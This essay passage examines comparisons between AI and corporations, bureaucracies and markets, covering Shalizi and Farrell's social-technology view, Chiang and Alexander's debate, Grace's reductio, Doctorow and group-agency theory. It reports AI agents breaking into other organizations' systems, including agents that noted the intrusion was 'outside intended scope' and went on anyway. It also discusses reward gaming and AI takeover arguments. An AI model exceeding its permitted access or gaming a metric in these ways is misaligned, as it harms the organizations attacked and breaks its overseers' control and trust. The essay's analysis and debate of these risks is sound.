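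According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though they did not say they expected one.

Chollet probably still holds much of his 2017 view. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?*, a personal blog post from April 2026, lists him among those who expect AI to level off near human ability and attributes to him the claim that AI is basically similar to earlier technologies, though this is only a second-hand summary. He doesn't seem to think machines must stay narrow, since in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company trying to build AI with general abilities.

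The real test of the sceptics' argument will come when AI does nearly all the research at some company. Researchers would then need to compare how long successive generations of AI take to make equal improvements, allowing for growth in spending and computing power. If that time keeps falling over several generations, AI does not face the obstacles that kept Intel's progress steady, and the fourth premise is false. If the pace rises once, perhaps to two or three times what it was, and then stays there, Naam and Chollet will have been right about the bottlenecks. The single doubling that Anthropic may have seen is consistent with either outcome.

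## Markets, bureaucracies and language models as social technologies

The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in a short blog post in November 2010, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity had already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and said it was over by the end of 1918.

Shalizi found that that period had everything people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially in ways nobody could predict, and human life changed profoundly. People also created "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", namely the market system and modern public and private bureaucracies. He thought these systems had "an implacable drive" to absorb more and more of the world. He chose "drive" because "purpose" sounded too human for systems that calculate ceaselessly but aren't intelligent in the way people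 are.

He called this a semi-crank notion, and the post is more a checklist than an argument. The end date is hard to defend, since antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers all came later. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who often writes with Shalizi, dropped the end date in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. He treats AI as the latest stage of an ongoing transformation.

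Shalizi's post came out twelve days before "Invaders from Mars", Stross's post about corporations as aliens. Shalizi and Stross had at least one reader in common, Peter Frase, who responded to Stross and is on Shalizi's list of bloggers who linked to his post. That doesn't show that Stross took anything from Shalizi. Their claims also differ, since Stross attributed aims to the corporation, which Shalizi was careful not to do with his systems.

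### The shoggoth

In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror novel from 1931, shoggoths are shapeless creatures that an alien race, the Old Ones, made as servants. The Old Ones controlled them by hypnotic suggestion until they acquired "a dangerous degree of accidental intelligence". Some learned to imitate their masters' voices, and the shoggoths eventually rebelled. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* takes its title from the novel.

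According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted the earliest known picture of a language model as a shoggoth on 30 December 2022. The picture shows two of the monsters. One is labelled GPT-3, after the OpenAI language model. The other wears a small smiley-face mask and represents the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The joke is that this training makes the model look friendly but leaves it alien underneath. When an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

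The picture of AI as a shoggoth spread among people who feared that AI would turn on its makers. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) adopted the picture in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, but rejected the fear. They wrote that the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy are shoggoths that people have lived among for centuries. All three turn the scattered knowledge of millions of people into something simple enough to use, as prices do in Hayek's example of tin, but they can also crush a person without anyone intending it.

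Farrell and Shalizi thought people stay free by setting monsters such as markets and bureaucracies against one another. Bureaucracy limits the market, for example, and democracy holds officials to account. They asked how language models would change that balance.

DeLong found Farrell and Shalizi too gloomy. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, he argued that the threat these systems pose to freedom is only a third of the story, because they also make people far more productive and collectively more intelligent. He called humanity an "anthology intelligence", one that knows much more than any of its members. Farrell replied that he and Shalizi agreed people couldn't do without such systems, and the two later borrowed the phrase "anthology intelligence".

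### Coarse-graining

Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea with Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Gopnik had long argued that language models are cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, which let people use what others have found out. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science*, added a comparison with markets and bureaucracies. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were used to train the model.

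A social technology is a systematic way of organizing relations among people. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi argue that such technologies work by coarse-graining, which means replacing a complicated situation with a summary that keeps some features and discards the rest. When two situations have the same summary, anyone who sees only the summary has to treat them alike and can't tell which one it describes.

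Prices, election results and figures for national output are all summaries that discard information, and they can fail badly when the discarded information matters. Farrell and colleagues say that before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

Summaries also affect who gets what. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers needn't inspect every load. If the top grade allows up to 5 percent dirt, a farmer who brings wheat with 1 percent dirt gets the top price, while another who brings the same amount with 7 percent gets less. The owner of the grain elevator can mix the two loads into one with 4 percent dirt and sell it all as top grade. Wheat with 1 percent dirt earned farmers the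 same price as wheat with 5 percent, so the owner could profit from the difference. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical.

A language model summarizes a huge body of text as statistical patterns, which it uses to predict what comes next. Because its training rewards good predictions on average, it tends to do best on common cases and worst on rare ones. Suppose an office has 1,000 claims to decide, of which 20 are unusual. A method that gets every ordinary claim right and every unusual one wrong is 98 percent accurate. Another method that gets the unusual claims right but 49 of the ordinary ones wrong is 95.1 percent accurate. Training for average accuracy favors the first method, even though all of its mistakes fall on people whose lives don't fit the pattern.

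### A benefit claim on a form and in a model

Suppose a cleaner claims a disability benefit. Her illness comes and goes, so on about ten days a month she can't climb the stairs to her flat, and on most other days she works. In March her employer paid her three months of overdue wages at once.

The official form asks whether she can climb a flight of stairs, yes or no, and how much she earned in March. She ticks yes, because on most days she can, and enters the full sum. The form has no room for her bad days or for the reason behind the large payment. An official who sees only her answers can't tell her from a healthy person with a good job, and refuses the claim.

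This loss is fairly easy to find, because every applicant answers the same questions. An adviser who has seen several such refusals can trace them to the question about stairs. The cleaner can appeal, and the ministry can add a box for illnesses that vary. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the *Economist* essay, Farrell (2023) noted that people can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision.

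Now suppose the ministry lets her write a letter instead, and a language model condenses it into a paragraph for the official. She describes her bad days in her own words, and the summary probably mentions them, because many letters describe illnesses that vary. Her overdue wages are more unusual, and the model might write that she earned a high wage in March, since that is what such a figure normally means. The official concludes that she was well enough to work full time and refuses the claim.

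This time the missing fact is hard to find, because the official has read a fluent summary that the cleaner may never see. Another claimant with the same history might have succeeded by describing it differently. The cleaner loses the money either way, while the ministry saves the time an official would have spent reading the whole letter. The model may well serve most claimants better than the form did, but the people it fails would find it harder to discover what they have in common, rather like the farmers in Chicago.

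Farrell and Shalizi also quote a 2019 paper by the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on how officials and algorithms handle unusual cases. An official can use such a case to rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm applies the categories it has already learned and may do so with too much confidence. This is a fair description of a good official, but one rushing through many letters might also miss the overdue wages.

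### Neither institutions nor models as agents

List and Hillis compared organizations with AI because they thought both had goals. Farrell and Shalizi keep the comparison but deny that either has goals. Farrell writes that describing markets as artificial intelligences is the same mistake as calling language models intelligent. He compares markets and language models to a Ouija board, where the pointer seems to have a mind of its own because many hands are moving it.

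In his 2025 essay, DeLong combines this view with Stross's phrase "slow AI". He also calls his slow AIs shoggoths, and they include democracies, ideologies and professions, with their bar exams and tenure reviews. He says none of these is an AI in the sense of a computer program. Combining the two ideas hides a disagreement, because Stross's slow AI pursues revenue, while Farrell's shoggoth can't pursue anything. DeLong also thinks the new shoggoths are fast and potentially autonomous, which is a stronger claim than Farrell and Shalizi make.

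DeLong's reference list includes a July 2011 post by Stross with "Slow AIs" in its title, which would be six years before the Leipzig speech. The entry may be a mistake, since Stross was calling companies organisms and aliens a few months before the listed date.

Coarse-graining alone doesn't show that a language model is more like a bureaucracy than a mind. Farrell and Shalizi say that no organism can grasp its surroundings in full detail, and they give the example of macaques, which exchange signals of submission instead of remembering every fight. If animals and people also rely on lossy summaries, then coarse-graining doesn't distinguish institutions from agents, and the claim that models aren't agents needs other support.

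Farrell and colleagues base their concept of an agent on what people and other animals can do. Agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models only generate text and have no conception of truth, and that making them bigger won't change this. They accepted that nothing in principle rules out an artificial system with the abilities of an agent.

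In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi argues that telling a language model to be an agent does not make it one. A model estimates the probability of each possible continuation given the text so far, P(continuation | prompt). The instruction changes the prompt, so the model produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. In his view, it is no more an agent than a card catalogue is a librarian, and it doesn't even have a goal in the way a thermostat does. He jokes, for readers who know cybernetics, that its goal may be to forget the prompt, since a model left to write forever would drift towards the same long-run mix of text whatever the prompt had been.

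Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* supports Farrell and Shalizi and tries to explain why people see agents anyway. It applies the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács's idea that relations between people can come to look like independent things. It also recalls that in one of several ways Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper said the singularity might happen, large computer networks "and their associated users" wake up together, which is much closer to the comparison with organizations than a lone thinking machine is.

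### Models in place of people

In *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023), Shalizi wrote that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". The comparison is most open to attack on this point. A reader of Language Log objected that any human organization would end if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would not. Another reader replied that Farrell and Shalizi were rejecting this point, not overlooking it. The disagreement matters even if nobody expects extinction, because a language model, unlike a market, can already do some of the work of an individual clerk.

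In 2025 Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argued that AI able to match people at every kind of decision could overcome the limits of human officials that Simon described. They wrote that a single system might do all of a bureaucracy's tasks quickly and without emotion, but warned that it could also be inscrutable and threaten freedom. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote that orders lose accuracy as they pass down a chain of managers, whereas with AI a chief executive could give an order and millions of agents would immediately obey it.

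Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials, besides carrying out orders, have to choose between aims that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, which gave jobs to unemployed Americans in the 1930s, had to weigh immediate help against stimulating the economy. Suppose one plan helps 100,000 people now and creates 20,000 lasting jobs, while another helps 60,000 and creates 50,000. If a lasting job counts the same as helping one person now, the first plan scores higher, by 120,000 to 110,000. If a job counts double, the second scores higher, by 160,000 to 140,000. Somebody has to decide how much a job counts before a computer can calculate which plan is better.

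They also doubt that AI would end the struggle between leaders and subordinates. Senior Chinese officials have judged provinces by figures such as economic growth, and local officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders switched to reports written by a language model, local officials could fill the model's sources with flattering documents.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI would govern perfectly, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could replace officials, since people have no objective way to weigh such aims either. A ministry could let a model choose and get decisions about as defensible as the ones it gets now. It would then run with fewer people, and the comparison with older bureaucracies would fit it less well.

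### Models that act

The other half of the objection is that models now do more than write. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, says that criticizing AI has become harder since the "agentic turn", because companies now sell agents that produce software to act in the world. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, describes trying such tools for two weeks. He was surprised that they could carry out projects with minimal instructions, and became much less certain that artificial general intelligence was nonsense. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems without authorization.

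Shalizi could be right about prompting but wrong about what it means in practice. If another program runs the commands a model writes, a model that writes what an agent would write next does roughly what an agent would do. His description also omits that companies now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, as well as by having them predict existing text. He acknowledged in a footnote that training on human feedback moves a model away from the patterns in its original training text, but he didn't discuss whether this could give the model goals.

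Farrell and Shalizi published the Knight essay before those disclosures. The closest they come to addressing them is their argument that language models aren't optimizers, although optimizers adjust them during training. They cite a 2026 study by Alexander Hägele and colleagues for the claim that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason. This counts against the fear that a model would pursue one goal single-mindedly, like the paperclip maximizer. It is less reassuring about break-ins, because a muddled agent with network access can still do damage.

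Evans has moved closer to treating models as agents. He co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which describes groups of AI agents "beginning to fork and collaborate at scale". *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also treats models as agents and presents safety as partly a property of the institutions they operate in. On this view, the dispute rests on a false choice, since people are agents too and still need rules, markets and courts.

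### Evidence that would separate the views

Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to test their approach against predictions of superhuman AI. They think such a test would unfairly favour them, because a detailed description is more likely to be accurate than a stylized argument. That may be true of the two outlooks as a whole, but several of their claims are specific enough to check.

If prompting explains everything a model does, the model's apparent goals should change when the prompt changes. Researchers could give an agent the same job in many different wordings, block whatever it tries, and see what it does next. If it kept finding new ways to reach something its instructions never mentioned, or had forbidden, that would be strong evidence against Shalizi's view. A thermostat would pass a simple version of this test, but Shalizi denied that models have even the kind of goal a thermostat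 has. Researchers could also put agents in surroundings whose rules differ from anything in their training and see whether they work out the new rules and keep using them. Farrell and colleagues named this ability as one mark of an agent.

The claim about rare cases is easier to test and matters more to the cleaner. A ministry could give the same ordinary and unusual cases to experienced officials and to successive language models, and have independent experts judge the decisions. Farrell and Shalizi would expect the models to keep doing worse on the unusual cases, even as their average performance improved. If new models matched the officials on those cases too, one of the theory's main practical warnings would be much weaker, whether or not anyone called the models agents.

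## Whether the comparison supports or weakens the case for AI risk

People who agree that companies and AI are alike draw different conclusions about AI risk. Bengio uses companies that exploit loopholes to explain why AI is dangerous. Others conclude that people should stop worrying about AI and worry about companies instead. Better experiments could help settle whether language models are agents, but they would not settle this disagreement.

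### Chiang's strawberry fields

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI tasked with picking strawberries. As it redesigned itself to pick more, it might decide to destroy civilization and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a BuzzFeed News essay published that December, Ted Chiang asked why so many technologists took this scenario seriously. He suggested that they were used to technology companies, which also pursue growth single-mindedly and try to destroy their competitors.

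Chiang's central idea is insight, the ability to recognize one's own condition and patterns of behavior. The strawberry picker can solve problems that no human could, but it never considers whether its plan is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He thought corporations lacked insight too, because although their managers are presumably capable of it, capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and teaches them to accept whatever the market decides. He found it ironic that people hoped to give machines friendly goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good.

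He saw a second likeness in the lack of outside control. People who predict such AIs assume that nobody will be able to switch them off, and governments hardly regulated the internet. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang thought the fears of AI were probably sincere. He rejected the idea that technology companies spread them to distract people from the companies' conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been giving the loudest warnings, and he was complacent about AI. In Chiang's view, billionaires expected a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves, and so they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He asked companies to rethink how they practised capitalism, not to give it up.

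### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered in January 2018 on Slate Star Codex with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble superintelligent machines, since he saw both as non-human optimizers. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise know what people value and not care.

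Alexander objected to what Chiang inferred from this. If two things are alike because they share a mechanism, the existence of one doesn't show that the other is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody argues that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build a fusion plant.

The example also limits what Alexander's side can claim. Stars show that fusion is possible, but gravity holds their hot gas together and a power plant needs some other method, so they don't show that anyone will soon sell electricity from fusion. Corporations similarly show that an artificial system can pursue a metric at people's expense, but not that a machine could do so well enough to cover the Earth in strawberries.

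Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusted the claim that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines. He described amateur therapists who, when a patient says her husband hates their children, tell her that she is the one who hates them, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. Anyone can invent such an explanation, whether or not the fear is justified. As a parody, he suggested that physicists believed in black holes because superstar scientists like Einstein sucked up money that should have gone to the arts.

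The worry about AI didn't start in Silicon Valley. Alexander traced it to Bostrom in Oxford and to Yudkowsky, and noted that philosophers such as David Chalmers had endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. He compared Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because some of the Hollywood celebrities who campaign against it behave badly. This analogy shows that Chiang's reasoning is poor, but it makes the evidence for the two dangers look more equal than it was. Climate scientists had decades of measurements, whereas in 2018 the case for an AI catastrophe rested mainly on arguments about machines nobody had built.

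### What Chiang claimed about AI

Several of Alexander's commenters replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only to introduce it. Readers had already disagreed about this in December 2017. Salon (2017) presented the piece as an essay on what would happen if predatory capitalism destroyed life on Earth. The blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley* treated it as advice to worry less about superintelligent machines.

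The commenters were right that Chiang's main demand, that companies behave better, doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Alexander therefore went too far when he wrote that Chiang used the analogy to prove that fears of AI were absurd. But some of Chiang's claims are plainly about AI, and those need separate support.

One is his remark that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as well picture a kindly genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems. A commenter on Slate Star Codex answered that if superintelligence could take any form, only a lack of imagination would make someone think most forms were safe. Another pointed out that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory wouldn't stop a different laboratory from building something worse.

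Chiang also said that AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, didn't make him worry about superintelligence, partly because its methods were no use for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs. This was a fair comment on the technology of 2017, but an AI can be dangerous without physical skills, as OpenAI agents showed in July 2026 when they broke into the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

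He wrote that sincere fears need not "reflect a real threat", which is true of any fear. He then repeated the projection argument, saying that these fears instead reflected technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

Chiang's most important claim is that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. He assumes that insight corrects bad goals. But if the machine's only goal is to grow strawberries, reflection would only lead it to conclude that its plan is working.

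Evidence from 2026 counts against his assumption. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes reasoning that the agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack. They noted that the break-in was "outside intended scope", but continued, writing that the task was otherwise impossible and that they saw "peers doing it". Such reasoning may not show why a model acted, but noticing the problem evidently didn't stop the agents. Chiang had described managers similarly, as people capable of insight whose companies give them no reason to use it.

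### Grace's reductio

Katja Grace made a more careful sceptical argument in August 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She took a standard argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and replaced AI with corporations. In simplified form, with X standing for either of them, the argument runs:

1. X pursue goals.
2. Their goals differ so much from people's that achieving them would leave the future about as bad as an empty universe.
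3. X can take control of the future from people, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.
4. The future will therefore very likely be bad.

Each premise is somewhat plausible when X means corporations. Companies that pursue goals tend to make more money, nobody knows how to write all of human welfare into a company's objectives, and large companies can do far more than any individual. Yet people don't generally consider the problems with corporations "existentially deadly", as Grace put it. If the conclusion is false for corporations, at least one premise must be too.

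This is a reductio ad absurdum, which discredits reasoning by showing that it leads to a false conclusion. It doesn't show which premise fails, or whether that premise also fails for AI. Grace suggested that people might be safe from corporations because their human members can restrain them, or because corporations aren't smart enough or coherent enough to be a threat. She argued that anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AI is different.

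Yudkowsky argues on Arbital, though not in reply to Grace, that corporations have limits that might not apply to an AI. He says they do not pursue goals consistently, since an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal liability. He also says their goals are not ruinous enough, because even a tobacco company's staff would object to being turned into paperclips. Companies would also have trouble taking control, because they face rivals, governments and trading partners whose people think as fast as their own. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the legal risk would get only part of the benefit.

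That answer meets Grace's demand, but each difference is a prediction about future machines and needs its own evidence. Grace doubts the premises about AI's goals and power. She thinks that small differences in values might be harmless, and that taking over the world takes so many resources that it is rarely the best way to achieve anything. In one of her examples, AI systems try to increase Amazon's market share "within broad legality". People buy far too much, but killing everyone never looks like a good strategy. The example works mainly because the systems respect the law, which means their makers have already solved a good part of the alignment problem.

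Others question whether the historical record is as reassuring as she suggests. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are a better test because they are the most powerful human organizations. They have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. The reply also suggests that some companies would keep nuclear weapons if governments let them. If so, corporations have a fairly good record partly because governments, which are more powerful, restrain them.

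Survival is also weak evidence that a risk is small. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been 1 percent a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country to test a nuclear bomb. The chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026 would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 percent. Nuclear war is an imperfect parallel to human extinction because it might not kill everybody, but the calculation shows that a serious danger can persist for decades without causing a disaster. The forum post concludes only that the history of governments doesn't clearly support either side.

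### The argument in 2026

Doctorow avoids Grace's reductio by accepting its conclusion about corporations. In April 2026 he appeared on a panel with Bengio in Montreal and wrote about it in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, a post on his blog Pluralistic. He called limited liability corporations "artificial lifeforms" that had escaped human control and endangered the survival of the species. He doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so, so he rejects the argument when it is applied to AI.

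A day earlier, in Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* (2026), he had argued against legal rights for chatbots because they are more like corporations than like watersheds, which some environmental activists want the law to treat as persons. He also called it madness to ascribe personalities to corporations and call some moral and others immoral. Yet in the post about Bengio, he calls corporations "remorseless" and "malevolent". He was probably borrowing his opponents' language, since in 2015 he had described companies as neither hostile nor sympathetic to humans.

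The post's title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to believe in God because the possible gain is infinite and the possible loss is finite. Doctorow thinks Bengio's case for precautions has the same form, and asks how anyone would know they had lost the bet after spending $1.4 trillion. But companies spent that money on building AI, while Bengio was arguing for measures to make it safer. Pascal's argument is suspect because it works however small the probability that God exists. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a July 2026 review of Doctorow's latest book, cites the writer Ozy Brennan's reply that public policy routinely accounts for 1 percent risks.

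In the book, Doctorow writes that a conscious being is not a word-guessing program, and that making such programs bigger won't produce superintelligence any more than a horse will "foal a locomotive". The reviewer replies that a corporation may not be conscious either, and that Doctorow of all people knows how much harm corporations can do. This is a good reply because it uses his own comparison against him. He could still argue that AI isn't competent enough to be dangerous, but the comparison with corporations can't show that.

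Doctorow also offered Bengio what he called a side-bet. He proposed that people first build free and open alternatives to American technology platforms and defeat the corporations, which might leave nobody able to build the AI that Bengio fears. If the danger remained, Doctorow would help fight it. Whoever is right about AI's intelligence, the offer makes sense to the extent that companies are building it, but it fails if AI becomes dangerous before the companies lose their power.

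Other commentators have made similar arguments since the agents' break-ins became public. The title of Cook's *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* goes on to blame "dumb billionaires". But Cook also writes that a superintelligent AI would probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants, which is a reason to fear the AI as well as the billionaires. Budde, in *Profits before people*, says that technology is neutral and the danger lies in the economic system, and adds that AI accelerates an existing problem. If it does, the technology affects how bad the problem gets, and slowing AI could help even if the economic system stayed the same.

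ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* draws on the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies worked to weaken measures against smoking, and a large oil producer's public statements contradicted its own climate projections. This history is a good reason not to let AI companies write their own rules, but a poor reason to disbelieve warnings about AI. The tobacco and oil companies played down the dangers of their products, whereas several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their own products could be very dangerous.

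Doctorow used the same form of argument about weapons in *AI doomerism is misplaced*, a June 2026 Salon interview. He said that if an AI controlled nuclear missiles, "The problem is the nukes." As long as the missiles exist, though, the chance of a war depends partly on how reliable the system controlling them is.

### A test for arguments from the comparison

Arbital names two ways of misusing the comparison. "Precedented therefore harmless" is the argument that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations, which people already live with. "Derailing" means calling corporations the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. The charge of derailing would be unfair to someone who simply prefers to write about companies like Amazon. It fits better when a writer ranks the two dangers, and calling one of them "real" usually implies a ranking.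 Doctorow at least gives a reason for his ranking, arguing that superintelligence is unlikely.

A more general test is to name the mechanism that companies and AI share, and ask whether the conclusion follows from that mechanism alone. Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers for each parcel they scan as delivered, and trains an AI system to maximize the number of deliveries recorded. Some drivers scan parcels and leave them in a hedge. The AI learns to record a delivery whenever a van passes the house. The shared mechanism is that both are rewarded for recorded deliveries, which don't prove that customers have their parcels.

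The firm should therefore check with its customers in both cases. This doesn't show that the AI will seize the depot, which would require abilities and aims that the scans give no information about. It also doesn't show that the AI will be as easy to manage as the drivers, who may feel ashamed, report one another or worry about losing their jobs.

In Chiang's comparison, companies and AI both pursue a goal without stopping to reconsider it. That is a reason to worry about anything that works this way, so it can't support his view that the fear of AI doesn't reflect a real threat. Grace's argument passes the test if she claims only that people who fear AI more than companies must explain the difference. To conclude that AI will turn out no worse than companies, she would have to show that whatever restrains companies will also restrain AI.

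By the same test, Russell and Bengio's comparison with companies is a good reason to expect some harm from AI, but not to expect extinction.

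## Whether organizations act independently of the people in them

Much of the comparison's force comes from the idea that a company can pursue aims its own people did not choose. Paul Krugman rejected that idea in his 2010 reply to Stross, quoted in Futurismic. He argued that greedy individuals, not "immortal hive-minds", had brought down Lehman Brothers, the insurer AIG and Anglo Irish Bank in the financial crisis. He said such people had used companies to enrich themselves and often wrecked them in the process. He conceded that faceless corporations play some part in politics, but thought the worst offenders were identifiable people with large personal fortunes.

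The evidence on bankers' pay partly supports him. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in 2010 that Lehman's five top executives took out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, so they stayed rich after the bank failed. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that bank chief executives kept their shares going into the crisis and lost heavily on them, so many of them probably believed in what their banks were doing.

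A Futurismic reader sided with Krugman and called the corporation a "cardboard scapegoat for shifting blame". He compared it to a car, whose parts work together to make it move while a person decides where it goes. If a drunk driver wrecks the car, he argued, the driver should go to prison. Another reader thought Krugman and Stross were both right, because the corporate form protects greedy people and also encourages everyone else to go along with them.

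Looking only for guilty individuals can also let people escape blame. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because English law required prosecutors to identify a guilty senior individual, and they could not. List uses the disaster as an example of a "responsibility gap", in which the individuals involved bear less blame in total than one person would for causing the same harm.

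List wants to hold both the company and its people responsible. He holds managers responsible for what they knowingly carry out, directors and owners for what they authorize, and founders for how they design the organization. This answers the scapegoat objection in principle, but prosecutors may find it easier to settle with a company than to convict its managers. American banks paid well over $100 billion in settlements after the financial crisis, and hardly any senior bankers went to prison.

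### A board that disagrees with its directors

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that a group's judgment can differ from its members' even when nobody is greedy or careless. Suppose a company's three directors agree that the company should build a factory if demand will grow and the company can afford the loan, and otherwise should not.

| Director | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford the loan? | Should it build? |
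|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building the factory and a majority opposes building it. If the board votes only on whether to build, it rejects the factory. If it votes on the two reasons and adopts the conclusion that follows from them, it builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose.

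Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of his examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Most of them think the danger is serious, most think the protection would work, and most think they can bear the loss of pay. But each worker rejects one of these three points and so opposes the purchase. If the group decided by majority vote on each point, it would buy the protection even though none of its members supports doing so.

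The trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions on connected questions:

- It accepts any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' opinions on that question.
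- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments that includes whatever follows from them.

A group therefore has to give something up. It could require a larger majority, but with three questions, List and Pettit's rule for guaranteeing consistency requires more than two-thirds. On a board of three that means unanimity, so the board in the example would settle none of its questions. It could let one person decide, which is roughly what many companies do, but then the company's judgment is that person's. Or it could derive the conclusion from its votes on the reasons, even when a majority rejects that conclusion.

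The problem can also build up over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently choose, whatever its members now prefer. Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose has to keep its commitments consistent, and that a group that does so has a mind of its own.

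The theorem proves only that members' opinions on a question don't always determine the group's judgment on it. Two boards whose directors hold identical opinions can reach opposite decisions if they vote on the same questions in a different order. But anyone who knows all the directors' votes and the voting rule can predict the result, and people chose the rule. The theorem doesn't show that the board wants anything, or how often real boards face the dilemma. It gives some support to Gierke's theory that groups are real, but none to Luhmann's claim that organizations don't consist of people. Jensen and Meckling, who described a firm as a nexus of contracts, could treat the voting rule as one more contract.

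Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that the dilemma depends on people voting sincerely. Suppose the board votes on the reasons, and Brandt cares most about stopping the factory. He can say that demand won't grow, although he thinks it will. Costa sincerely says the same, so a majority now rejects one of the reasons and the board rejects the factory. The directors get the outcome most of them wanted, and the rule that was supposed to make the board's judgment independent of theirs has made no difference. Moen concludes that observers should study the members and stop treating groups as agents.

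His argument works best in a small committee whose members can guess how the others will vote. It is weaker for a large company, where the person who judges demand may work in a different department from the one who judges the loan and may never learn the final decision. Strategic voting also makes the minutes misleading. They will record that demand isn't going to grow, which two of the three directors don't believe, and later managers may rely on that record.

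*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea of group agency on the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish their individual reasons. The study examines how later courts treated decisions in which the majority's reasons did not support its verdict. If the Court had a mind of its own, later judges should treat those decisions as resting on a coherent set of reasons. However, in every known case, the Court's decision was the verdict that most of its judges preferred, and lawyers found such cases confusing as precedents. The study concludes that this mismatch between reasons and verdict is a lesson about how to design institutions and does not reveal a group mind. This is good evidence about a court that votes on the verdict, but weaker evidence about a company whose policies commit it to following its reasons.

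### From group agents to AI

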